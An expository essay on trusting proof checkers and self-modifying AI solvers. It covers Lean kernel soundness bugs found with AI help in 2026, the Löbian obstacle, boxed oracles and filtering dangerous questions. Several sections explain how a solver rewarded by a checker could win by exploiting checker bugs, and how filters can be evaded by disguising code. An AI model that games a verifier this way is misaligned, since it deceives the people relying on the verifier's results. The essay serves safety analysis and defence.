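The project is unfinished, but it has already exposed a bug in Lean. Carneiro got stuck while trying to prove that a shortcut in the kernel was harmless. He worked backwards from the obstacle and found a contradiction that Lean would accept. The Lean developers fixed the bug after he reported it. Testing would probably have missed it, because it appeared only in expressions nested millions of levels deep.

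### Searches for proofs of False in 2026

Lean and Rocq users call a contradiction a proof of *False*, the statement that is supposed to have no proof. Rocq's developers keep a public list of its critical bugs, and Carneiro attributes Rocq's recurring soundness bugs to the many interacting features in its kernel.

Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly to avoid soundness bugs, and nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 added kernel features for speed, which introduced some soundness bugs. Between July and September 2026, people working with AI models found several more.

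The first fix, on 22 July, was for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a false theorem accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator processes the untrusted files in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as inert data, and compares it with a trusted file that states the theorem.

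Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar helped develop Candle, and a comment quoted in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle. Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

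skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account at length. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. The kernel had left out a check on some inductive types. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug of its own, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was fixed a week before the report on Lean. Kumar's proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. The official kernel's bug worked even through comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned users. The error was in the program, and Lean's theory was unaffected.

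The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel and describes five of them as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof past comparator unless an external checker was also in use. Most of the other changes were precautions.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, reports that two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, which manages memory while a Lean program runs. All three needed specially constructed input, so they endangered only people checking proofs from sources they didn't trust. An OpenAI agent later produced two different exploits for one of the kernel bugs, and nanoda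 caught both. Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the other kernel bug, but the developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, did not have that bug.

A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September relied on a bug outside Lean's kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the security company was using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review when it found that the logical definition and compiled code for one of Lean's text operations gave different results. A Lean proof can rely on compiled code if the user is willing to trust the compiler, and in that case the mismatch was enough to prove anything. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the extra assumption. Carneiro calls the feature that lets proofs rely on compiled code "unsound by design" and left it out of lean4lean, and Mathlib avoids it. The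 Lean team fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report, and the mismatch within five days.

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, mentions that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, and acknowledges that somebody might find a very serious new one tomorrow.

### Where the problem domain meets a machine

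Selsam's runtime bug could be turned into a proof of False only on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. A computer's memory can't affect whether a statement follows from some axioms, but it can affect whether the computer accepts a file as a proof, and this bug made that a soundness problem. The same release also made Lean require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results. Even a program with a correctness proof runs on software that the proof may not cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a test of a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime it ran on.

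The solver can't influence whether the Collatz conjecture is true, so that question belongs to a causally isolated problem domain. Whether the verifier will return 1 for a file is not isolated from the solver, because the solver writes the file. The two questions have matching answers if the verifier is sound and the file contains a genuine proof or disproof. If the verifier has a bug, a solver that is rewarded for getting a 1 can also get it by finding the bug. AI companies have a reason to train models on this kind of reward, because a proof checker can grade a very large number of attempts without human help.

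None of the attacks required the solver to model itself. Each faulty proof depended on details of the kernel, the compiler or the memory manager, and would have worked whoever submitted it. If the three provers that use ZFC's axioms all submitted Kumar's file to the same checker, they would get the same result. In terms of the four kinds of self-model, the attacker needs no self-description, self-recognition or belief about where its own computer is, and the only part of the world it needs to model is the checker.

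Withholding the checker's code from the oracle, as the Arbital variant of Alice's box does, therefore removes more useful information than withholding the oracle's own code would. The protection is limited when the checker is public software. Lean's source code and bug reports, for example, are on the internet, so a model trained on them may have learned a good deal about the checker before anyone seals the box. A solver that gets many attempts can also learn about a hidden checker by seeing which files the checker accepts.

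Exporting a proof as inert data restores some isolation by keeping the solver's own programs from running next to the kernel. That would have blocked Hulin's attack, but it doesn't stop one like Kumar's, because if the kernel has a bug, the exported data can still trigger it.

### Using several independent checkers

The obvious remedy is to check the same proof with several programs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for any person to read, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for cross-checking. Different people have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a strong argument where errors are accidental, because an honest proof would have to trigger a bug in each of two checkers by chance, and both bugs would have to lead to the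 wrong answer.

If the two checkers have different bugs, a solver searching for exploits can try to construct one file that triggers both, as Kumar's did. It then hardly matters how rarely ordinary proofs trigger either bug. The second checker still makes the attack harder, because someone has to find two bugs and trigger both in the same proof. Anyone using an up-to-date nanoda in July would have caught the Collatz proof, which is why the Lean developers told users to keep both programs current.

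Checkers may also be less independent than they look. Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code. He deliberately kept the two similar, which makes anything he proves about lean4lean evidence about the C++ kernel too, but also makes lean4lean less useful as a second check. Lean4lean also runs on the Lean runtime, whereas checkers built without that runtime were unaffected by Selsam's memory bug.

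Even programs with no common code can share mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checker entries in late November 2026, in languages that include Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs, although lean4lean also rejected seven valid ones. Nine other entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of those nine, written in five languages, accepted the same one. Some of the six are variants of a single project, but they have four project names among them, so writing a checker in a new language doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be different. A perfect score is also limited evidence, because developers can download most of the tests and fix whatever their checkers get wrong.

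Using more checkers doesn't help if the theory they all implement is inconsistent, since a correct checker would accept a proof of the contradiction. Nor does it help if a theorem's formal statement means something different from what readers think. Lean also lacks a complete, independent mathematical description of its rules, so in borderline cases the rules are whatever the official kernel accepts. Two checkers may then disagree without either having an obvious bug. The Arena lists such cases separately and leaves them out of the scores.

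Verification and independent checking work better together than either does alone. A correctness proof like Candle's rules out every error of a certain kind in one program, including errors nobody has imagined. A second checker offers some protection if one of the proof's assumptions is wrong, such as an assumption about how the processor behaves, provided the checker doesn't rely on the same assumption. A Candle-style theorem for Lean would need at least the missing parts of Lean4Lean and a verified runtime. Verifying the handling of inductive types would be especially valuable, because the Collatz bug was in that part of the official kernel and Carneiro has not yet verified the corresponding part of Lean4Lean.

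*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet on how long a false proof could fool people. Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, bets that within a year somebody will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. He expects models trained on proof checkers to cheat, and to do so more subtly as they improve. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he bets that people will notice in time. An exported proof is inert, so investigators can load it safely and examine it however they like. In the Collatz case, writing the faulty definition back out as ordinary Lean code produced an error, because Lean's front end made the check that its kernel had missed.

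Thomas's argument requires that somebody keep the proof. In the variant of Alice's box that discards the proof, the people outside would have only the verifier's output of 1, and no way to find out later whether the verifier had a bug.

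## When a prover must trust proofs it has not seen

A discarded proof also causes trouble for other solvers. Suppose a second prover, working from the same axioms as the oracle, tries to use the oracle's theorem as a lemma but has only the verifier's output of 1. If it also has a proof that the verifier is sound, it can conclude that the theorem has a proof. To conclude that the theorem is true, it needs the further premise that whatever these axioms prove is true.

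*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. Let T be the prover's theory and write □A, as before, for "T proves A". The prover has □A and needs the conditional □A → A to derive A. By Löb's theorem, T proves that conditional only if T proves A. If the oracle's theorem is genuine, T proves A and therefore the conditional, but this doesn't help the prover find either proof. The derivation of Löb's theorem turns any proof of the conditional into a proof of A, so looking for a proof of the conditional first is no shortcut.

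A prover that uses ZFC can accept an unseen theorem of PA, because ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true. It can't accept an unseen theorem of ZFC on the same grounds. The obstacle depends on how strong the prover's theory is compared with the theorem's, so it remains even if the prover has no record of which axioms it uses and doesn't recognise ZFC as its own theory.

### Weaver's four cases

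*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four situations in which the obstacle arises, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each involves a machine M that reasons in T and may act only after proving a certain sentence A. In an isolated domain, the act might be printing "yes" in answer to a question.

In *Naturalistic trust*, M builds an assistant machine that proves theorems in T and signals when it has proved A. When the signal arrives, M can conclude □A but not A. To conclude A, M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

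*Reflective trust* involves only one machine. Even when the proof of A is astronomically long, M might find a short proof that T proves A, and even an algorithm that would write out the long proof. This shows that M could prove A with enough time, but M still may not act.

The programmer can repair both cases with a simple new rule that lets M act on □A whenever it may act on A. M still can't infer A from □A, but it no longer has to. The rule is safe if T is sound, because T then proves □A only when A has a proof, and what T proves is true. Consistency isn't enough. If PA is consistent, so is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. But this second theory proves that PA proves 0=1, and hence that the theory itself proves every sentence. Under the new rule, a machine using this theory could take any action.

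*Reflectively coherent trust* concerns a condition of the form "for every n, A(n)". M may be able to prove that T proves every instance but still be unable to prove the general statement. In Weaver's example, A(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in T". By the argument that Heck used against Artemov, T proves that it proves every instance. If T could infer the general statement from this, it would prove its own consistency. The simple rule doesn't help, because it requires a proof that the general statement is provable, and M knows only that each instance is. Unlike in the two earlier cases, where a proof of A existed that M hadn't seen, the general statement here may have no proof.

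*Disjunctive trust* arises when M proves "A or □A" without proving either half. Either half would permit the action. For example, T proves "Con(T) or □Con(T)", because an inconsistent theory proves everything. If T is sound, it proves neither half.

Weaver rejects two bolder rule changes. One is to treat "A is provable" as A wherever it occurs. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, it proves 0=1. Under this rule, that becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which amounts to the claim that PA is inconsistent. The other change is to add a truth predicate to T. If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, the theory becomes inconsistent. If it doesn't, M can still prove that it could prove A by using the predicate, which leads back to the original problem.

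### An oracle that designs better oracles

Jim Babcock proposed a mathematical oracle that improves itself by answering questions. The proposal adapts Anna Salamon's idea, as Babcock credits it, of an AI that cares about what happens in an ideal world rather than in the real world that contains its transistors. Babcock couldn't make the idea work for an agent that maximises a utility function, but thought it might work for an oracle.

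In this scheme, a question is a property, and an answer is an object together with a proof that it has the property. An oracle's *strength* is defined relative to a probability distribution over questions and a number of steps t. It is the probability that an idealised computer running the oracle on a random question halts within t steps with an answer that a proof verifier accepts. The designers ask an oracle for a stronger program that is guaranteed to shut down when it finishes. They then run the new program and ask it the same kind of question.

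This problem domain is causally isolated because nothing a physical machine does can change what a program would do on an idealised one. Babcock hoped that an oracle judged in this way would have no reason to design successors that look for ways out of their box, but conceded that successors that do look for ways out might be the easiest kind to produce.

The question still refers to systems like the solver. The requested object is an oracle, and the number s describes the solver's own program, although the solver can treat it like any other number. If the distribution includes requests for better oracles, a successor's strength also depends on how well it designs its own successors.

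None of these references requires the solver to trust its successor. To show that a program B is stronger, the solver must prove that B prints files that the verifier accepts, often enough and soon enough. It doesn't have to prove that the theorems in those files are true. If B is the current oracle with a faster search, an ordinary argument comparing the two searches is enough. Each answer B later gives comes with a complete proof, which the people outside can check with the same verifier. This works just as well for the thousandth successor, even if nobody understands its design.

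Small changes to the scheme would bring the obstacle back. Suppose the designers ask for a program that prints only true theorems, and B searches through all proofs in T with no time limit. A proof that B never prints 0=1 is then in effect a proof that T is consistent. With a limit of t steps, a finite calculation could settle whether B prints 0=1, though it might be far too long to carry out. Or suppose that the oracles save space by storing theorems without their proofs, and later oracles need those theorems as lemmas. A later oracle must then infer A from □A, as Weaver's M must.

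The scheme has another weakness, unrelated to Löb's theorem. The definition of strength includes the verifier. If the designers define strength using the code of a real checker, and that checker has a bug like the ones in Lean's kernel, a program that exploits the bug could "answer" every question almost immediately. That program would have the greatest possible strength, and the current oracle could give a valid proof that it does. The idealised computer doesn't prevent this, because it runs the same faulty code.

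### Trusting only weaker theories

If M uses ZF and its assistant reports which of ZF's axioms it used to prove a sentence A, M can infer A without seeing the proof. This works because, for any finite list of ZF's axioms, ZF proves "if A follows from this list, then A". Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, mention set theorists' interest in principles of this kind. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the inference, because the finite list is weaker than ZF as a whole. Every proof uses finitely many axioms, so the method works for any single theorem. However, M can't use it to vouch in advance for everything a successor will prove, unless the successor keeps to a list that M knows beforehand.

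To trust all the theorems of a theory, a prover needs a stronger theory. This suggests a descending chain, in which each prover's theory proves that the next prover's theory is sound. The proof assistant Nuprl has a rule with this structure. It lets the user infer A from "A is provable", but each use of the rule has a numbered level, and the proof of A may use the rule only at lower levels. The drawback is that each prover in the chain is weaker than the one before, and a chain that starts at a finite level eventually ends.

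Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to continue such a chain forever without letting any of the theories fall below a chosen strength. One of these, Marcello's Waterfall, leads to the *procrastination paradox*. As *Vingean Reflection* explains, each agent believes that its future self will achieve the goal, so it's willing to put the goal off, and does so forever. Demski and Garrabrant say that agents that trust their future selves without reason are typically consistent but unsound. An isolated solver could fail in the same way if it were an oracle that may either answer a question or build a successor to answer it. If each oracle proves that its successor will get the question answered, they may all build successors, and no answer ever appears. Babcock's oracles can't do this, because each has to deliver an answer within t steps.

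### A countdown in place of a chain

Two other constructions, a modified waterfall and *parametric polymorphism* (called model polymorphism in later work), avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented parametric polymorphism in the proof assistant HOL4. The method requires a way to infer A from "A is provable", so they built that first.

HOL4 can describe its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar call the described logic inner HOL and the logic in which the user works outer HOL. Kumar and others had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model in which the inner copy of a sentence means the same as the original. A program of about 1,800 lines works through the sentence from its smallest parts upwards and produces a HOL4 proof that the two meanings agree. For almost any sentence A, including a false one,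 the user then gets a theorem in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves A, then A.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the result assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, and the inner proof can't use that assumption. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If the inner proof assumes n such cardinals, the outer theorem has to assume n + 1.

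Model polymorphism offsets this extra cardinal against a countdown. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that can replace itself. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs a new version v only if it receives a proof of this sentence:

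*For every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).*

The designers want to prove the same sentence about the original system, v₀. They check directly that v₀ is safe while it makes no updates. It is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it would install is safe for t updates. Each of those versions comes with a proof of the required sentence, and if LCA(t + 1) holds, the reflection principle shows that the version is safe for t updates. So LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀), as required. The extra cardinal matches the extra update, and whoever writes the next version can use the same argument.

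The designers still have to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that one can construct, in ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a model of HOL where this holds, although that assumption is much stronger than necessary. The guarantee also has to take the form of a countdown, but this prevents procrastination, because a system that always leaves its task to a replacement fails when no updates remain.

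*New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, explains that few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and that theory alone might give a poor idea of the engineering difficulties. The most important difficulty came from HOL's type variables, and the earlier theory had given no reason to expect it. Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system for later work.

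### Comparing checkers

A prover can also avoid claims about truth. Milawa is a theorem prover that starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones. As Kookamara describes it, the first checker verifies a proof that the second accepts only formulas that the first would accept, the second does the same for the third, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such a proof, because the proof is about which formulas two programs accept, not whether those formulas are true. When Milawa relies on the new checker, it treats a formula as proved once it has established that the first checker would accept some proof of it. This is in effect the simple rule that repairs Weaver's first two cases. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015) adds evidence of soundness down to the machine code.

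Milawa's later checkers can't prove anything new, but they make proofs shorter or faster to check. Being unable to prove new theorems hardly restricts Babcock's oracle, since an oracle's strength is only how often it finds an acceptable proof in time. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an alternative for HOL, in which a new checker could accept additional theorems if it came with a proof that they are true. This would require their large-cardinal assumption.

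Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies a similar requirement to programming languages whose programs can change their own interpreter. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but a small gate accepts it only with a Lean proof that the changed interpreter conservatively extends the original. The gate accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's own rules can change only through another gate one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of this repeated reflection among the open questions.

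### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own repair deals with all four cases. He adds a predicate J to T, where J(A) means that A is *assertible*, that is, has a perfect rational justification. From A one may infer J(A). He includes no axiom for the reverse step, from J(A) to A, because such an axiom would affirm all justifications at once, including any that depended on the axiom itself. If every instance A(n) is assertible, then so is "for every n, A(n)", and J(A or B) implies J(A) or J(B). A final axiom states that the other axioms are assertible.

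The enlarged theory can prove, line by line, that everything in an arbitrary proof of its own is assertible. It therefore proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency (Con) is assertible, written J(Con). This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the theory can't derive Con from J(Con).

M may now act on J(A) whenever it may act on A. Here □A means that A is provable in the enlarged theory. M can get □A from an assistant's signal or from knowing that it could write out a proof of A, and J(A) follows from □A. If M knows that every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is the general statement. If M has proved "A or □A", then J(A) follows in either case.

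The drawback is a weaker logic, without the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain J. Suppose L is the sentence "L is not assertible." If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the theory proves that L is false. With the law of excluded middle, the theory could then prove J(0=1), and M could do anything.

Weaver proves that if T is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is again not enough, and the counterexample is again PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent. The designer therefore has to believe that T is sound before adopting the rule. Oddly, if M may print "consistent" once it has proved that its axioms are consistent, the rule lets it do so straight away, and a machine with inconsistent axioms could do the same.

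Letting a successor act for itself is harder than letting it prove theorems, because M then has to affirm in advance every judgment the successor might make. Weaver's solution for this case uses an endless sequence of numbers with no definite values, each one more than the next. He doubts that any standard solution exists. An isolated oracle has the easier problem, since its successors only produce proofs.

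The obstacle also affects formal logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular ones become inconsistent once their agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes axioms from which Löb's theorem can't be derived. The designer of such a logic can drop the axiom that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, but a prover's designer can't remove the corresponding property of provability, P3, because it is a mathematical fact about proofs.

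### The objection from program verification

Programmers routinely prove things about programs without proving that the logic they use is sound. For example, they can justify replacing one sorting method with a faster one by showing that both return the same lists. Critics of research on the obstacle argued that self-modifying systems could do the same. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, but a system chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones it can verify.

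Defenders replied that the obstacle is a system's inability to prove that whatever it proves is true, not undecidability. The designers of the first system can't examine the millionth, which a much more capable system will have designed using principles the designers don't know. They would like to argue that every successor is safe because each system installs a successor only after proving it safe. This assumes that what the systems prove is true. The designers can make that assumption, but the first system needs the same argument for its own successors and can't prove the assumption. A critic who thinks a system is safe because it demands proofs of safety is making an inference that the system itself can't make.

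The two sides also disagreed about whether a self-modifying system would need formal proofs. Ordinary human reasoning doesn't seem to run into Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff answer that risk accumulates over many modifications. If each of a billion modifications independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, at least one disaster would be almost certain, whereas proofs from true axioms add no separate risk at each step. They acknowledge that their logic fits most real environments poorly and that the problem remains open for agents that reason with probabilities. Logical induction, a later theory, gives such agents a limited form of self-trust. A commenter on their announcement thought research on this one model was unlikely to be relevant because advanced AI could take so many forms.

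For a mathematical oracle, the critics have the better argument. Nobody needs to know in advance that the millionth oracle will prove only truths, because people can check each proof when it arrives. The defenders' argument is stronger when a successor takes actions that nobody can check beforehand or returns conclusions without proofs.

### The cost of complete proofs

An isolated solver faces the Löbian obstacle when it accepts a statement because the statement is provable. For example, it might rely on a lemma whose proof another machine has discarded, or on a proof that it could write out but hasn't. A solver that hands over complete proofs avoids the obstacle, even if the theorem is about a copy of the solver. The user still has to trust the theory and the checker, but the solver doesn't have to prove that either is trustworthy.

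Some proofs are too long to hand over. Provers can often shorten them by *computational reflection*, which means proving once that a fast procedure gives correct answers for a limited class of statements, then running the procedure instead of writing out each proof. This avoids the obstacle when the class is narrow enough for the theory to prove the procedure correct. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 review in which John Harrison found no evidence that computational reflection had ever made an otherwise infeasible method of proof feasible, although it sometimes saved a lot of time. They also note that a Coq library for computational reflection was later instrumental in verifying the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.

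## Questions about programs that contain or resemble the solver

A proof can settle a question about a copy of the solver only if the solver finds the proof in time. A programmer who has the solver's code can write a question that the solver can't answer correctly within its time limit, however well it reasons.

### Program D

Suppose the solver receives a program's code and has a billion steps to say whether that program outputs 1. It uses no random numbers, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. Program D contains a copy of this solver and works as follows:

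1. D writes out its own code and forms the question "Does D output 1?"
2. D runs the copy of the solver on this question for a billion steps.
3. If the copy answers "yes", D outputs 0. If the copy answers "no", D outputs 1. If the copy gives no answer, D outputs 0 by default.

D can write out its own code without receiving it as input. As in the fixed-point lemma, it contains a template and instructions for filling in the template with the template's own text.

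If the solver answers "yes", so does the copy, and D outputs 0. If the solver answers "no", D outputs 1. Both answers are wrong. The solver can avoid an error only by not answering. In that case D outputs 0, so the correct answer was "no".

This happens even if nobody runs D. D's code determines its output, and nothing the solver prints can change that output, so the problem domain is causally isolated. The correct answer still depends logically on the solver, because it varies with what the solver's program does in its first billion steps.

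D always halts, so a longer calculation gives the answer. If it takes two steps to simulate one step of another program, D needs about two billion steps to run the copy, and a solver that simulates D needs about four billion. A solver with five billion steps can run D to the end and report the result. Even the original solver can do this if it works by simulating whatever program it receives and is allowed to continue past a billion steps. After about four billion steps, its simulation of D outputs 0 and it correctly answers "no", because D simulated only the solver's first billion steps. A programmer could then write a new version of D that runs its copy of the solver for five billion steps.

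Unlike extra time, knowing that D contains the solver doesn't help the solver answer the question. Suppose the solver correctly assumes that the program inside D is itself. It can work out that both answers would be wrong, and that if it prints nothing for a billion steps, D outputs 0. But it can't use that result to answer "no" within the billion steps, because it would then have printed something. Recognizing itself does give the solver a reason to give up early, which saves time.

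A prover that prints only what it has proved from true axioms will print no answer about D, even if it has no self-model. People who trust those axioms can therefore see at once that D outputs 0. The prover can't use this argument, because it would first have to prove that it never prints a falsehood. If it could prove that quickly, it would print "no" in time and be wrong. D's output, unlike the consistency of ZFC, can be proved in the prover's own theory, because a full record of D's run is a proof. But the prover can't find any proof of D's output within a billion steps.

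Recognising oneself is more useful when a wrong answer carries a penalty and a refusal doesn't. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a betting game with the same structure as D. A predictor with the agent's source code works out which of two boxes the agent will pick, then puts minus $1 in that box and $3 in the other. An agent that ignores the predictor's model of it expects to profit, so it keeps playing and loses $1 each time. The agent can decline to play if it takes the model into account.

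### A variant that copies the answer

If we change D so that it outputs 1 when the copy answers "yes" and 0 when the copy answers "no", either answer is correct.

| Solver's answer within a billion steps | Output of D | Output of the copying variant |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0 (solver wrong) | 1 (solver right) |
| "no" | 1 (solver wrong) | 0 (solver right) |
| none | 0 | 0 |

Any guess about the copying variant is correct, but a solver that tries to simulate it runs out of time. No facts outside the solver determine which answer it should give, and self-fulfilling predictions present the same choice among several correct answers. D contains the solver in exactly the same way as the copying variant, which is answerable, so containing the solver isn't what makes D unanswerable.

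### The halting problem and the time hierarchy theorem

The usual proof that no program solves the halting problem uses a program with the same structure as D, but without a time limit. Suppose some program, the predictor, could always tell whether a given program halts. We could then write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, halting if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping if it is "halts". The prediction would be wrong, however long the predictor took to make it. D's question is easier, because D stops after a known number of steps.

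Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer can solve more problems if it has more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, Turing machines can solve some problems in about n² steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in about n steps. The proof uses a program that reads the code of any machine, runs that machine on its own code up to a time limit, and outputs the opposite of its answer. Every machine that finishes within the limit therefore gives a different answer from this program on at least one input. The program needs somewhat more time than the limit because it has to simulate each machine and count its steps.

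D alone wouldn't prove the theorem. The answer to D is a single bit, and another solver could store that bit in a table. That solver would get D right immediately but fail on a version of D that contained its own code. The proof therefore needs infinitely many inputs, one for every machine.

### Most questions about the solver are ordinary

A solver can count the lines of its own code, or check whether that code divides by zero on a particular short input. It can also work out what a copy of itself outputs for 6288 + 1048 by doing the sum.

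The solver can correctly predict the output of some programs that contradict it. Suppose a program runs a copy of the solver on the question "Is 7919 prime?" and outputs 0 if the copy answers "yes" and 1 if it answers "no". The solver can work out that 7919 is prime, that the copy will answer "yes", and that the program will therefore output 0. Making this prediction doesn't make it false, because the copy is asked about 7919, not about the program's output.

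A version of D that waits only a million steps for its copy of the solver is also harmless to a solver that works by simulation. The copy is still simulating when the million steps run out, so the program outputs 0. The solver reaches this output after about four million of its billion steps and correctly answers "no". D itself causes trouble because it runs the solver on the same question for the solver's full billion steps and then reverses the answer.

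None of this makes solvers less useful on other problems. Aaronson told a reader that most people in AI shrug at the limits Gödel and Turing found. An AI system doesn't have to be infallible to match or exceed human mathematicians.

### Filtering out dangerous questions

Designers might still want to keep D away from the solver. The natural filter would reject any program that behaves like the solver, or that runs another program that does. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, rules out a perfect filter of this kind. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

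For any program A, one can write a program T that first runs A, ignores the result, and then answers questions exactly as the solver does. T behaves like the solver if A halts, and never answers if A runs forever. A filter that always correctly determined whether T behaves like the solver would therefore solve the halting problem.

A cautious filter could still reject every program that behaves like the solver, as long as it also rejected some harmless ones. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply if every permitted program has a fixed time limit, because the filter can run such a program to the end. But a filter with enough time to run D could itself answer the question about D.

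The filter and the solver together also form a larger solver. A programmer who has the code of both can write a version of D for the pair, and the pair must then give a wrong answer or none. At best, the filter can refuse the question, which is better than giving a wrong answer.

The simplest filter rejects any question that contains the solver's source text, but it is easy to defeat. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that a program that recognises its copies by comparing text will fail to recognise a copy with a single changed comment. An attacker could also rename variables in the solver's code, translate the code into another programming language, or store it in compressed form and unpack it when D runs. The filter also rejects harmless questions, such as how many lines the code has.

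A restricted list of permitted questions avoids this problem, because the designers only have to make sure that nothing on the list can express D, rather than recognise every disguised form of D. Yudkowsky's provability oracle is an extreme example, since it receives only theorems fixed in advance. A longer list needs more care. Allowing any question about whole numbers, for example, would be useless as a restriction, because Gödel's coding turns "D outputs 1" into a statement about whole numbers.

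Designers could instead permit questions about any program that is certain to stop within about a hundredth of the solver's time. The solver could then answer every permitted question by simulation, including questions about programs that contain it. But a solver is most useful when it can predict a program's output without running the program, and this rule excludes the long-running programs, where prediction would save the most time.

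### Programs that prove things about each other

The copying variant has a counterpart in game theory. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Without that access, each would do better by defecting, whatever the other did.

CliqueBot is one program that can cooperate safely. It cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Any opponent that defects against CliqueBot has different code, so CliqueBot defects too. However, because CliqueBot compares text, it defects even against another CliqueBot whose code is formatted differently.

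FairBot, which is more flexible, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, the rule seems circular, because each cooperates only if PA proves that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and all of them either expected both programs to defect or gave an invalid argument that both would cooperate.

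In fact both cooperate. Call the programs Red and Blue, and let A be "Red cooperates" and B be "Blue cooperates". With □ standing for provability in PA, PA can reason as follows:

1. □A → B, because Blue cooperates if there is a proof that Red does.
2. □B → A, because Red has the same rule.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, and lines 1 and 2 then apply.
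4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, and both find the proof. Red and Blue can be written in different programming languages and can even use different theories, provided both theories contain enough of the reasoning above. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate.

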